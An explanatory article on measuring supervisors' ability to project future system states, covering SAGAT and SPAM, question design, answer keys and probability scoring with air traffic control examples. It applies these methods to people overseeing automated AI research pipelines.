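# Measuring projection: testing supervisors on future system states and experiment results

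## Projection as the third level of situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's perception of the elements of a situation, comprehension of their meaning and projection of their future state. Researchers who study how people work with machines use the term for what a pilot or an air traffic controller must keep in mind as the task changes. Projection, the third level, is knowing what the system is about to do. Researchers measure it by asking people to predict what the system will do and comparing their answers with what happens.

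Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, published the usual definition of situation awareness in 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working alongside AI systems, quotes it and numbers its three levels. Level 1 is perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space". Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

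An air traffic controller sees two airliners on a radar screen. The first is flying east, level at 33,000 feet. The second is flying north at 37,000 feet and losing 1,000 feet a minute. Reading those heights and directions correctly is level 1. Level 2 is understanding that the pair is a possible conflict, because their tracks cross and the second airliner is descending toward the height of the first. Level 3 is predicting when they will meet. If both aircraft are four minutes from the crossing point, the second will have lost 4,000 feet when it gets there, and the two will be in the same place at the same height. A controller who has worked this out can turn one of them now, because they know how soon the conflict will occur as well as that it is possible, which is all they would know at level 2.

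Each level depends on the ones below it. If the controller had misread 37,000 feet as 39,000, they could have reasoned correctly and still predicted that the second airliner would be a safe 2,000 feet above the first at the crossing. A wrong prediction alone is therefore not enough to identify at which level the error began.

The same levels apply to a supervisor, meaning a person who oversees an automated system and can intervene in it. The National Academies include a system's projected performance among the things people must be aware of to oversee AI. They also describe work "on the loop", where a system acts too fast, or on too much data, for anyone to step in before an error happens. The supervisor can still switch the system off or change how it behaves from then on. Knowing how the system will behave is more useful for this than knowing about single actions, which are over before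 a person could respond.

### Freezing the screen and timing the answer

A projection question is a test question about what will happen in the system after the question is asked. An example is "Will these two aircraft come within five miles of each other in the next five minutes?" The question's horizon is how far into the future it extends, in this case five minutes. There are two main ways to ask a person at work such questions.

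Endsley's own method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The controller works simulated traffic until, at an unpredictable moment, the simulation stops and the screens go blank. The controller then answers questions from memory about the present, such as each aircraft's position and altitude, and about what will happen next. Then the simulation resumes. The experimenter marks each answer right or wrong against the simulator's data. *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) reports two studies in which these interruptions did not change the behavior under study.

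The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed in the 1990s, questions controllers while their screens stay on and the traffic keeps moving. The controller first gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when the work allows. The delay before accepting measures how busy the controller is, and the time from question to answer measures situation awareness. The rationale is that controllers don't need to memorize what the screen already shows. Someone with a good grasp of the traffic answers quickly, either from memory or by knowing exactly where to look, while someone who has lost track has to search. Wrong answers still count against the controller, but most questions are easy enough with the screen in view that speed separates people better than correctness does.

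The two methods therefore treat memory differently. Under SAGAT, a controller who can't recall an aircraft's height has failed the question. Under SPAM the same controller glances at the screen and loses perhaps a second. For projection questions the contrast is weaker, because the screen shows the present and the answer lies in the future. A visible display supplies the heights and speeds, and the controller still has to work out what follows from them. (How well either kind of score tracks skill on the job is a matter of dispute.)

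### Two ways to get the future wrong

Endsley also listed the errors that can occur at each level. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, a study of 200 reported incidents in hospitals, reproduces the list. Five of the list's ten entries concern perception, including data that was never available and data that a person saw and then forgot. Three concern comprehension, and only two concern projection. The projection errors are a missing or incomplete mental model and over-projection of current trends.

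A mental model here is a person's working knowledge of how a system behaves, built up mostly by experience. Suppose the second airliner is still level at 37,000 feet, and flights to its destination always begin their descent a few miles further on. An experienced controller expects the descent before it shows on the radar. A trainee who is new to that airspace lacks this model and can't predict the descent from the screen, however carefully they read it.

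Over-projection means extending a current trend past the point where it will stop. Suppose the airliner descending by 1,000 feet a minute in the earlier example is cleared to descend only to 35,000 feet. A controller who knows this but forgets to apply it will project the descent to 33,000 feet, predict a collision that won't happen, and turn an aircraft unnecessarily. A controller can also over-project level flight by assuming it will continue when a descent is due.

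The two errors can produce the same wrong answer. The trainee who doesn't know about the descent will probably predict that the aircraft stays level, and so will a trainee who knows about it but over-projects and doesn't use that knowledge. They need different remedies, but a mark of "incorrect" doesn't distinguish between them. The incomplete model also appears twice in Endsley's list, under comprehension as well as projection. Someone who doesn't know how a system works will tend to misjudge both what it is doing now and what it will do next.

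### What there is to predict in machine learning

A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, many billions in the biggest language models. A computer sets these numbers in a training run. It feeds examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired output, adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this many times. A small run may take minutes on one chip, while a run for a leading model can take weeks or months on thousands of chips. Researchers test the trained model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

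Most experiments in this field change one thing and test whether it affects the score. Suppose a team suspects that repeated passages in its training text hurt performance. It trains one model on the original text and another on the text without the repeats, keeps everything else equal, and tests both on the same mathematics problems. The first gets 42% right and the second 44%.

That gain may not be real, because training involves chance. The adjustable numbers start from random values, and the examples usually come in a random order. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the random seed. Repeating a run with the same seed, and roughly the same software and chips, gives the same result, while changing the seed gives a slightly different model and score. If the team repeats the first run with two new seeds and gets 41% and 45%, the two-point gain looks much less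 impressive.

Endsley's levels fit this case fairly well. A researcher who reads the scores correctly has level 1, and one who recognizes that the gap is no wider than the differences between seeds has level 2. Level 3 is predicting roughly what a much larger run on the cleaned text will score before that run begins. A prediction written down before anyone sees the result is an experiment forecast. The same projection errors also occur. A score that has climbed from 70% to 80% to 90% with each tenfold increase in computing power can't go on to 110%, so someone who simply extends the line has over-projected. Someone who doesn't know that half of the test problems have leaked into the training text has an incomplete mental model and will be surprised by how high the score is.

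Predicting experiment results differs from predicting air traffic, though. Aircraft obey well-understood physics and follow published routes, and controllers look only a few minutes ahead, while the result of a training run may be weeks away. Researchers have useful rules for how a model's average error falls as runs get bigger, but these rules are much less help in predicting the score on a particular benchmark or the effect of an untried idea. It also wouldn't make much sense to blank the researcher's screen during the test. Researchers look things up all day, so a test that stopped them would measure something the job doesn't require, and they can't look up a result that doesn't exist yet.

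### Who runs the experiments now

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites one breakdown of AI researchers' work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Until recently, people did nearly all of this themselves, with software as a tool. An automated research pipeline consists of AI systems that propose, run and interpret experiments with limited human direction. These systems are agents, meaning models that can write and run programs and act on the results without a person typing each command. An agent might read the results of earlier runs, pick a change to try, write the code for it, start the training, restart the run if it crashes, collect the scores from several seeds,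 and write a summary. The person in charge may set the goal at the beginning and read the summary at the end. Before such automation, a researcher would also have watched the results come in during the steps in between.

Some of this is already ordinary practice. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes figures that AI companies could report to the public. The company estimates that Claude, its family of AI models, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from about 1% early in the year, and has some part in more than 90%. None of the work is fully autonomous. A Reuters story carried by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), adds that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

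OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the effort of agents in its research organization at 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor, as of mid-August. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025, although its computing power had also grown. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention.

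These are the companies' own counts, and OpenAI warns that activity of this kind is easier to measure than to interpret. Outside checks are only beginning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. The exact share of research that AI now does is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that it has grown quickly within a single year.

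The effect on the people in charge is harder to establish. Participants in the Georgetown workshop expected human oversight to decline as automation advanced. Toner and colleagues write that researchers already find it difficult to understand fully what AI systems produce, and that a faster process would leave less material that people can read and less time to read it. Oversight could conceivably improve instead, since a researcher who no longer spends the afternoon fixing crashed runs has more time to think about results and sees many more of them. But researchers have learned what a normal run looks like by handling runs, much as air traffic controllers build their mental models by working traffic.

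Anthropic screens every action its agents take before they carry it out. In August it made more than a billion such decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. These published figures measure control over single steps. An agent can pass every screen and still produce a result that nobody on the staff foresaw or could explain afterward. Asking staff to predict results in advance would test whether they can foresee them, which is also what a controller's projection questions are meant to test. If people no longer run the experiments, their predictions might show whether they still understand the work.

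## Writing questions about the future and fixing their correct answers

Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, questioned twelve air traffic control instructors while they handled simulated traffic. One question was "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?" Another was "Will DAL423 and FDX279 be traffic for each other, yes or no?" (Two aircraft are traffic for each other if they will pass so close that the controller has to deal with them together.) An experimenter can mark the altitude question by reading two numbers off the simulator, but marking the traffic question requires knowing about an event that hasn't happened yet and that a competent controller will try to prevent.

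Whoever writes a projection question also has to supply an answer key, meaning the outcome against which to score the prediction. Answers are usually marked against the state of the system at the freeze, according to Salmon, Stanton and colleagues in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, but for a projection question that state holds only the evidence from which someone could work out the answer.

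### From a supervisor's goals to a topic

An analyst could write hundreds of questions about a radar screen, but most of the answers would make no difference to the controller's work. Goal-directed task analysis is a method for finding the questions that matter to that work. The analyst interviews experienced people about their goals and divides each goal into subgoals. For each subgoal, the analyst lists the questions a person has to settle and the information needed to settle them, then sorts that information by Endsley's three levels. The information at level 3 supplies the topics for projection questions.

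Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, carried out this analysis for the controllers who handle aircraft between airports. They interviewed eight instructors twice each, for an hour and a half each time, and used re-creations of real incidents to prompt their memories. Because experts tend to summarize when they describe their own work, Endsley and Rodgers also compared the results with videotapes of seven simulated scenarios. They then gave all eight instructors a draft of the whole analysis to correct.

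Their top goal, flight safety, leads to the question about DAL423 in a few steps. Flight safety requires avoiding conflicts, which requires separating aircraft, which requires assessing how far apart they are and will be. The questions listed under that last step include "will aircraft cross?", "will aircraft overtake?" and "time until convergence?" Adding two call signs to "will aircraft cross?" gives nearly the same question that Durso and colleagues asked, although they chose their topics with the help of an expert controller.

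Endsley and Rodgers also distinguish the route an aircraft will follow on its present instructions from the route it would follow if the controller changed its altitude, speed or heading. A controller deciding which of two aircraft to turn needs to project both routes. In *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997) asked controllers seventeen questions. Several were about present routes, but none were about the effect of a possible instruction. Such a test omits much of what controllers use projection for.

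Researchers don't always agree on which questions are about the future. Endsley and Rodgers list the time until an aircraft reaches its assigned altitude under comprehension, although the event is in the future. Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson (2003), in *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, a report for the European air navigation organization EUROCONTROL, count "which of these two aircraft will reach its requested altitude first?" as knowledge of the current situation. The reason may be that simple arithmetic on current data gives the answer, but simple arithmetic can also predict many conflicts between aircraft. One laboratory's projection score can therefore include questions that another laboratory would leave out.

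The method also works outside aviation. Strater, Endsley and colleagues (2001), in *Measures of Platoon Leader Situation Awareness in Virtual Decision-Making Exercises*, applied it to infantry officers fighting in towns, for whom projection includes anticipating where and when the enemy will strike and how long reinforcements will take to arrive. Such topics may be harder to turn into questions than those in aviation, because an enemy tries to be unpredictable, while airline pilots mostly do what the controller expects. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, consider the analysis essential but warn that it is time-consuming and that testers have to tailor their measures to a particular role, system and mission.

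A topic can also be important but unanswerable. Endsley and Rodgers recorded what controllers would ideally like to know, including a pilot's intentions, and note that some of it may not be available from any existing equipment.

### Variable, horizon, format and timing

Controllers naturally use the phrase "traffic for each other", but two experts could disagree about whether a given pair of aircraft qualifies. "Lose separation" is stricter because regulations define it. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, give the American minimums of the time. Aircraft had to be at least five miles apart horizontally or, if closer, at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, which rose to 2,000 feet between altitudes of 29,000 and 45,000 feet. A computer can check this rule, so the question has a definite answer. The drawback is that a pair due to pass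 six miles apart counts as "no", even if any sensible controller would be watching it.

The choice of aircraft also matters. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, an entry on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, cites an experiment in which controllers recalled twice as much about "hot" aircraft, which they had been actively controlling, as about "cold" ones. A controller may well have stopped attending to a cold aircraft because they correctly projected that it would cause no trouble. If the experimenter then asks for its exact position in three minutes, the controller loses marks as a result of projecting correctly.

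Jeannot and colleagues base the horizon on the supervisor's role. A tactical controller instructs aircraft already in the sector, the block of airspace that one controller or team handles, and needs a short horizon. A planning controller arranges how aircraft will enter and leave the sector, and needs a longer one. As a rough guide to scale, the software for these jobs typically warns tactical controllers of conflicts 5 to 10 minutes ahead and planning controllers 20 to 30 minutes ahead. If the horizon is much shorter than the job requires, the answer is practically on the screen already, and if it is much longer, the answer depends on decisions that pilots and other controllers haven't made yet.

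The person answering a question and the person writing its key also need to consider the same period of time. Endsley, Mogford and colleagues asked controllers which pairs of aircraft had lost separation, or would lose it "if they stay on their current (assigned) courses". The printed question has no time limit, but the form on which an expert recorded the correct answers restricts it to the next two minutes. A controller who named a pair four minutes from losing separation would be right by the wording of the question, but the pair would be missing from the key. The question also includes losses that have already happened, so a controller could earn credit without predicting anything.

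Durso and colleagues used two-choice answers, which are quick to give and easy to mark but easy to guess. Each of their scenarios had three questions about the future. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least two right half the time, and in one analysis two right counted as good. An open question such as "which pairs will lose separation?" makes guessing nearly useless, but the experimenter must then decide how to score an answer that contains one correct pair and one false alarm. If the answer is a number, such as the minutes until two aircraft meet, the experimenter needs a tolerance band around the true value. The band would have to be wider for longer predictions, since a half-minute error matters much more in a two-minute prediction than in a twenty-minute one.

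The last choice is when to ask. SAGAT's random stops keep controllers from preparing for the questions, but many stops will come when little is happening. Durso and colleagues had their expert fix a suitable time for each question in advance. That works only while the traffic follows the plan, and Jeannot and colleagues point out that it often won't in a simulation with several connected sectors. For example, one controller might change an aircraft's altitude and remove the conflict that the experimenters had prepared for the next sector. Their solution is to have an experienced controller watch a copy of the screen and write questions as the traffic develops, about one every five minutes.

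The delay in answering also matters if the traffic keeps moving during the question. Durso and colleagues asked some of their questions by telephone, and the controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up and another four to answer. An airliner at cruising speed covers nearly two miles in that time. The experimenter should therefore log when they finish reading the question and start a five-minute horizon from then.

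### Predictions that change the outcome

A controller's prediction of a conflict can be self-defeating, because the controller will normally act to prevent the conflict, and if the action succeeds, the prediction turns out false. If the experimenter scores answers only against what happens, many correct warnings will count as errors, and the controllers who act on their warnings most effectively will lose the most marks. A controller who wrongly answers "no" may avoid a penalty, because someone else may notice the problem and fix it before the horizon ends.

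People can also make their own predictions come true. One question that Endsley, Mogford and colleagues used was which aircraft the controller would hand over to another sector in the next two minutes. Handing over aircraft is part of the controller's job, so a correct answer is evidence of a plan more than of foresight.

Even where nobody interferes, "nothing will happen" is usually a good prediction. In 1993 American en route centers handled about 37 million aircraft and recorded 430 operational errors, cases in which a controller let an aircraft get too close to another aircraft or an obstruction. Since that is about one error for every 86,000 aircraft, someone who always answered "no" to "will this aircraft lose separation?" would almost never be wrong. (The rate is this low partly because controllers prevented the other conflicts.) When an outcome's base rate (how often it occurs across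 all the cases in question) is so close to zero, the experimenter learns very little from a high percentage of correct answers.

The test-writer can correct this by picking moments when a conflict is coming. But if half of the questions concern real conflicts, controllers who notice will start to expect them, and predicting conflicts too readily, which would be a nuisance at work, will raise their scores. The test-writer therefore also needs plenty of pairs that look dangerous but aren't.

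Those harmless pairs also help keep a question from giving away the hazard. A controller who has overlooked DAL423 and FDX279 will look at them as soon as someone asks whether they will be traffic for each other. With the displays visible, the controller can find the conflict, answer "yes" and fix it. The experimenter then learns that the controller recognizes a conflict when someone points to it, which is a lesser skill than noticing it unaided. Blanking the screen prevents the immediate look, but the controller will remember the question when the simulation resumes. The SKYbrary entry notes that even selecting questions at random doesn't always prevent them from steering attention.

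An open question reveals less than one that names two aircraft, because the controller has to find the pair. If the experimenter names a pair, harmless pairs should come up often enough that hearing two call signs isn't itself a warning. It is also sensible to exclude what happens after a question from any measure of how well the controller manages traffic, since the question may have helped the controller.

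### Where the answer key comes from

The most direct way to find out what would have happened without further instructions from the controller is to run a copy of the simulation. The experimenter saves the simulator's state when the question is asked and later runs it forward with no new instructions. If the question was whether two aircraft would lose separation, and they do in the copy, the correct answer is "yes", regardless of what the controller did in the original run.

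This works well for a few minutes of traffic. It is harder in simulations where people play the pilots, because they or a software substitute have to act out the same few minutes again. In the experiment by Endsley, Mogford and colleagues, the simulated pilots followed scripts that specified when to depart from their routes, which at least makes a repeat possible. Over longer periods, the copy becomes unrealistic. After twenty minutes without instructions, aircraft have entered other sectors unannounced and run into conflicts that no controller would have allowed, so a planning controller's prediction shouldn't have to match the copy.

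Recordings avoid the need for a copy. In their 1997 study, Endsley and Rodgers took fourteen operational errors from the Atlanta en route center and re-created the ten minutes before each from radar data and voice tapes. Twenty controllers watched the re-creations. The screen went blank two minutes before the error, and the controllers answered questions, including which pairs of aircraft would lose separation if they stayed on their assigned courses. The outcome was already recorded, and the controllers could not prevent it.

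However, the tape also includes any action the original controller took in those last two minutes. If that controller gave an instruction, the recorded outcome can't be used to answer a question about aircraft that stay on their courses. Endsley and Rodgers also say that they don't know how a passive observer's awareness compares with that of someone doing the job. All fourteen recordings ended in an error. The controllers who watched them didn't know this in advance, but each saw several and may have begun to suspect it.

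A conditional question asks what will happen if nobody intervenes. Jeannot and colleagues give the example of asking whether US Air 1650 and Continental 707 will be in conflict "if no further action is taken". A controller who answers "yes" and then prevents the conflict can still be right. This wording deals with self-defeating predictions, at least in principle, and is probably the most useful single change a test-writer can make.

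The condition needs careful wording, though. "No further action" could mean that the controller gives no new instructions, or that pilots don't carry out existing ones. The phrase "current (assigned) courses" is also ambiguous, because an aircraft's current course may differ from its assigned one. Endsley, Mogford and colleagues were studying free flight, a proposal to let pilots choose and change their own routes. In some of their scenarios, pilots departed from their flight plans without telling anyone. For those aircraft, it isn't clear which course the controller should have projected.

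Another, more basic problem is that conditional questions are good at testing whether someone can work out where things are heading, but less good at testing whether they know when things will change. If a question asks what happens if aircraft stay on their current courses, extending the trend is the correct method, even where it would otherwise be over-projection. An experienced controller who expects a descent before it shows on the radar gets no credit for that knowledge, and may even get the answer wrong by using it.

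Where the outcome depends on chance, a single run gives only one of several possible answers. The experimenter can repeat the run many times from the same starting point while varying things like the wind and how quickly pilots respond. If the aircraft lose separation in 70 runs out of 100, the answer key is a probability of about 70%. The question should then ask for a probability rather than a "yes" or "no", which requires a different scoring method. But the result depends on what the experimenter chose to vary. If the runs differ only in the wind, they leave out the chance that a pilot mishears an instruction, and the key will look more certain than it should. Most laboratories also cannot do a hundred runs with human pilots.

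The remaining option is to ask an expert, which is the standard practice in SAGAT. According to the SKYbrary entry, projection questions require an experienced observer to make a judgment at each stop, as someone with "perfect" knowledge of the situation would. The expert may know every altitude and clearance (the instruction or permission a controller has given a pilot) but, like the controller, can't know the future. The answer key is therefore also a forecast, and the score measures how closely the controller's forecast agrees with the expert's.

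An expert's answer key is weak if the expert and the controller learned the same rules of thumb, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. A controller who sees something the expert missed will lose marks for it. If the expert has read the scenario script, the key may instead be too demanding. An expert who knows that a pilot will turn left in ninety seconds can write a key that no controller could match from the information on the screen.

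Jeannot and colleagues tell the expert to judge an answer by the situation at the moment the controller gives it, and to ask whether it reflects good air traffic control more than whether it is strictly correct. This is fair to the controller, who can't be blamed for a surprise, but it means a reasonable prediction that turns out wrong gets full marks. The score is therefore closer to a supervisor's appraisal than to a record of accuracy. The same expert also writes the question and hears the answer before rating it, so the controller's confidence could influence the rating.

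Expert answer keys would be more trustworthy if the expert wrote down an answer before hearing the controller's and a second expert answered independently. Where the simulator allows it, the experimenter can also run some of the situations forward and count how often the experts were right. If they were right nine times in ten, a controller who disagrees with them on one question in ten may have made no mistakes.

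### Failed projection or misread screen

Even when the answer key is correct, a wrong prediction may come from misreading the screen, and this is probably common. Endsley and Rodgers (1997) cite an earlier analysis of 33 incidents in which air traffic controllers had problems with situation awareness. The analysis attributed 69% of the problems to perception, 19% to comprehension and 12% to projection. The incidents were reported voluntarily, so these shares may not hold in general. But if the pattern is similar in a simulator, a test with only projection questions will mostly catch people who misread or overlooked something.

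Experimenters can solve this problem by pairing each question about the future with questions about the facts it depends on. In the earlier example, two airliners are four minutes from the point where their paths cross, and the northbound one is descending from 37,000 feet toward the other's altitude of 33,000 feet. The experimenter blanks the screen and asks whether the two will lose separation, then whether the northbound aircraft is climbing, descending or level. The correct answers are "yes" and "descending".

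| Northbound aircraft, according to the controller | Prediction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Descending | Yes | No sign of an error |
| Descending | No | Failed comprehension or projection |
| Level | No | Misread or forgotten screen; the prediction follows from it |
| Level | Yes | A guess, or an expectation that the aircraft will descend soon |

The experimenter should ask for the prediction before asking about current facts, because recalling that the northbound aircraft is descending gives the controller a hint. Asking about one fact may also not be enough, since a controller who knows about the descent could still have the altitude wrong. With a full set of reported facts, the experimenter can calculate what would happen if they were true, and compare the prediction with both that result and the real answer. If the prediction matches the calculated result but not the real answer,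 the controller has made a perception error.

The other approach is to leave the displays on, as Durso and colleagues did in part of their experiment. Forgetting then matters much less, but perception errors remain possible because people sometimes look at the wrong aircraft or miss a changed number. Leaving the displays on also doesn't separate comprehension errors from projection errors. Someone who reads both altitudes correctly and answers "no" may not have realized that the routes cross, or may have realized it and misjudged the timing. A further question, such as "do their routes cross?", is needed to tell which error occurred.

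### One question from first draft to use

Suppose a test-writer wants to ask about the two airliners and starts with the wording of Durso and colleagues: "Will these two aircraft be traffic for each other?" The topic is sound because assessing separation is one of the controller's main subgoals, but "traffic" is vague. The test-writer therefore changes the question to "Will these two aircraft lose separation?" Under the rules of the 1990s, aircraft at their altitudes lose separation when they come within five miles horizontally while less than 2,000 feet apart vertically.

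The question now needs a horizon. If both aircraft fly at eight miles a minute, they will still be about 23 miles apart in two minutes. They will come within five miles after about three minutes and 33 seconds, when the northbound aircraft will be only about 440 feet higher. The correct answer is therefore "no" for a two-minute horizon and "yes" for a five-minute one. Three and a half minutes would be a poor choice because the answer would depend on a few seconds. The test-writer picks five minutes, which suits a tactical controller and leaves a margin.

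The third draft is "Will these two aircraft lose separation in the next five minutes?" A controller answers "yes" and immediately tells the northbound pilot to stop descending at 35,000 feet. The aircraft pass 2,000 feet apart, which is legal. A second controller, facing the same traffic, answers "no", but notices the descent ninety seconds later and gives the same instruction, with the same result. The simulator's log contains no loss of separation in either case, so an experimenter who marks by the log would mark only the second controller correct, even though the first was the one who foresaw the conflict.

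So the wording has to include a condition. "If nobody acts" is too loose, because the aircraft will lose separation if the northbound pilot's clearance is to descend to 31,000 feet, but not if it is to 35,000 feet, as in the earlier example of over-projection. The question must assume that controllers give no new instructions and pilots follow their existing clearances. That is a lot to read out to a busy person, so the experimenter explains it before the session and keeps the question short: "On present clearances, will these two aircraft lose separation in the next five minutes?"

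The two clearances also provide a matched pair of test items. The clearance is to 31,000 feet in one scenario and 35,000 feet in the other, and only the call signs differ otherwise. A controller who answers "yes" to both has probably over-projected the descent or missed the clearance. After each prediction, the experimenter asks whether the northbound aircraft is climbing, descending or level, and what its assigned altitude is. A controller who knows the clearance is to 35,000 feet and still predicts a conflict didn't misread the screen.

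To determine the correct answers, the experimenter runs a copy of each scenario forward from the moment of the question, without new instructions. In the version with the 31,000-foot clearance, the aircraft lose separation, so the correct answer is "yes", even though the controller who gave that answer then stopped the descent and the one who answered "no" later resolved the conflict.

The copy should run more than once because the pilot may not descend at exactly 1,000 feet a minute. If the descent is slower than about 450 feet a minute, the northbound aircraft will still be 2,000 feet above the other when they have passed. If the descent is faster than about 1,700, the northbound aircraft will be 2,000 feet below the other before they come within five miles. If pilots in this simulator nearly always stay between those rates, the test-writer can keep the yes-or-no question. If they often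 don't, the test-writer can state the descent rate as part of the condition or ask for a probability.

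## Scoring a projection

A controller predicts that two aircraft will be closest in four minutes, but they are closest after four minutes and 40 seconds. The scoring rule determines whether that counts as a good prediction. It also limits what an experimenter can learn from a bad score, which may come from poor knowledge, misplaced confidence, a poor display or bad luck.

### Right or wrong within a band

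A tolerance band is the simplest way to score a numerical answer. In their study of re-created operational errors, Endsley and Rodgers accepted altitudes within 300 feet, speeds within 10 knots and headings within 15 degrees. The controllers got 59.7% of altitudes, 28.0% of speeds and 48.4% of headings right. Those questions were about the present, but an experimenter can score a predicted altitude the same way.

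The controllers' average error was 655 feet for altitude and 21.8 knots for speed, both about 2.2 times the error allowed, so the difference in percentages does not mean that they knew altitudes twice as well as speeds. The percentages differ because most of the altitude answers were close, though some must have been wrong by thousands of feet, while the speed answers were more often moderately wrong.

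The width of the band can reverse a ranking. Suppose two controllers each make ten predictions of the time until two aircraft meet. The steady controller is always 40 seconds out, while the erratic one is 10 seconds out six times and three minutes out four times. With a band of 30 seconds, the steady controller scores 0% and the erratic one 60%. Widening the band to one minute raises the steady controller's score to 100% and leaves the erratic one's at 60%. The average error is 40 seconds for the steady controller and 78 for the erratic one, which favors the steady controller but doesn't show that the erratic one is usually closer, so it is worth reporting both the average error and the percentage.

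The SKYbrary entry *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* repeats Mogford's 1995 question of whether only an exact match should count as correct. That would be too strict for most purposes. A sensible tolerance is the largest error that wouldn't change what the controller does next, and the experimenter should set it before seeing any answers.

A percentage also depends on which answers it includes. Endsley and Rodgers counted only answers about aircraft that the controllers remembered, roughly two-thirds of those present. If they had marked the forgotten aircraft as wrong, the altitude score would have dropped from about 60% to about 40%.

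### Scoring probabilities

If two aircraft lose separation in 70 out of 100 copies of a simulation, a controller who thinks the chance is 55% and one who thinks it is 99% will both answer "yes" when asked whether the aircraft will lose separation. Their answers will differ only if they are asked for a probability.

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a controller gives a 70% chance that two aircraft will lose separation, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if they do and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they don't. The experimenter averages these scores over all the questions. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

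The squaring gives forecasters a reason to state what they really believe. Suppose a controller believes the chance is 70% and considers stating some other probability, q. By the controller's own beliefs, the expected score is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

If a controller believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability of q, its expected squared-error score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when q is 0.7. Reporting 100% raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25. Without the squaring, the expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4q, so the controller would do best by reporting 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters can't expect to gain by misstating their beliefs.

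The 0.21 in the formula is the part of the score due to chance, and even a forecaster who states exactly the right probability can't remove it. An experimenter who has run the 100 copies can leave it out by scoring the answer against 70% directly. (Re-running a machine-learning experiment gives a similar estimate of the unavoidable error.)

The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A controller who says 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Suppose one controller puts the chance of a conflict at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and the conflict happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9.

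That sensitivity is useful for rare events, because one in a hundred and one in a thousand are very different risks. But a single answer of 0% for something that then happens gives an infinite score, which no number of good answers can average out. An experimenter can prevent this by accepting only answers from 1% to 99%, but this removes the rule's advantage for very rare events. For busy supervisors who answer in round numbers, the Brier score is probably the safer choice.

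### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

Suppose an experimenter asks two controllers how likely each of 100 pairs of aircraft is to lose separation, and 20 of the pairs later do. The first controller says 20% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish dangerous pairs from safe ones. The second says 60% for each of the 20 dangerous pairs and 40% for each of the 80 safe ones. These probabilities are badly calibrated, but they perfectly distinguish the dangerous pairs from the safe ones.

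Both controllers have an average Brier score of exactly 0.16, but the timid one would be far more useful in a control room. A colleague who knew about the timid controller's habit could read "60%" as "yes" and "40%" as "no", while nobody could get a warning from the cautious controller's answers.

The experimenter should therefore report the two qualities separately. For calibration, they can group the answers by stated probability and compare that probability with how often the event happened in each group. For discrimination, they can compare every dangerous pair with every safe one and calculate how often the dangerous pair got the higher probability, counting ties as half. The timid controller scores 100% on this measure and the cautious one 50%.

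### True-or-false statements with confidence ratings

When Endsley and Rodgers asked controllers which pairs of aircraft would lose separation, the controllers identified 86.2% of the correct pairs. But incorrect pairs didn't lower their scores, so with 13 aircraft on the screen, a controller who named all 78 possible pairs would have scored 100%.

McGuinness (2004) describes a method that counts false alarms and records confidence in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*. People read statements about the situation, such as "A column of enemy tanks is now leaving the city". They mark each one true or false and rate their confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Half the statements are false.

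The analysis comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise. The hit rate is the share of true statements a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false statements they accept. To calculate sensitivity, the experimenter converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, then subtracts the false alarm value from the hit value. Sensitivity is zero for someone who accepts true and false statements equally often. Response bias is a separate measure of how readily the person says "true" when unsure.

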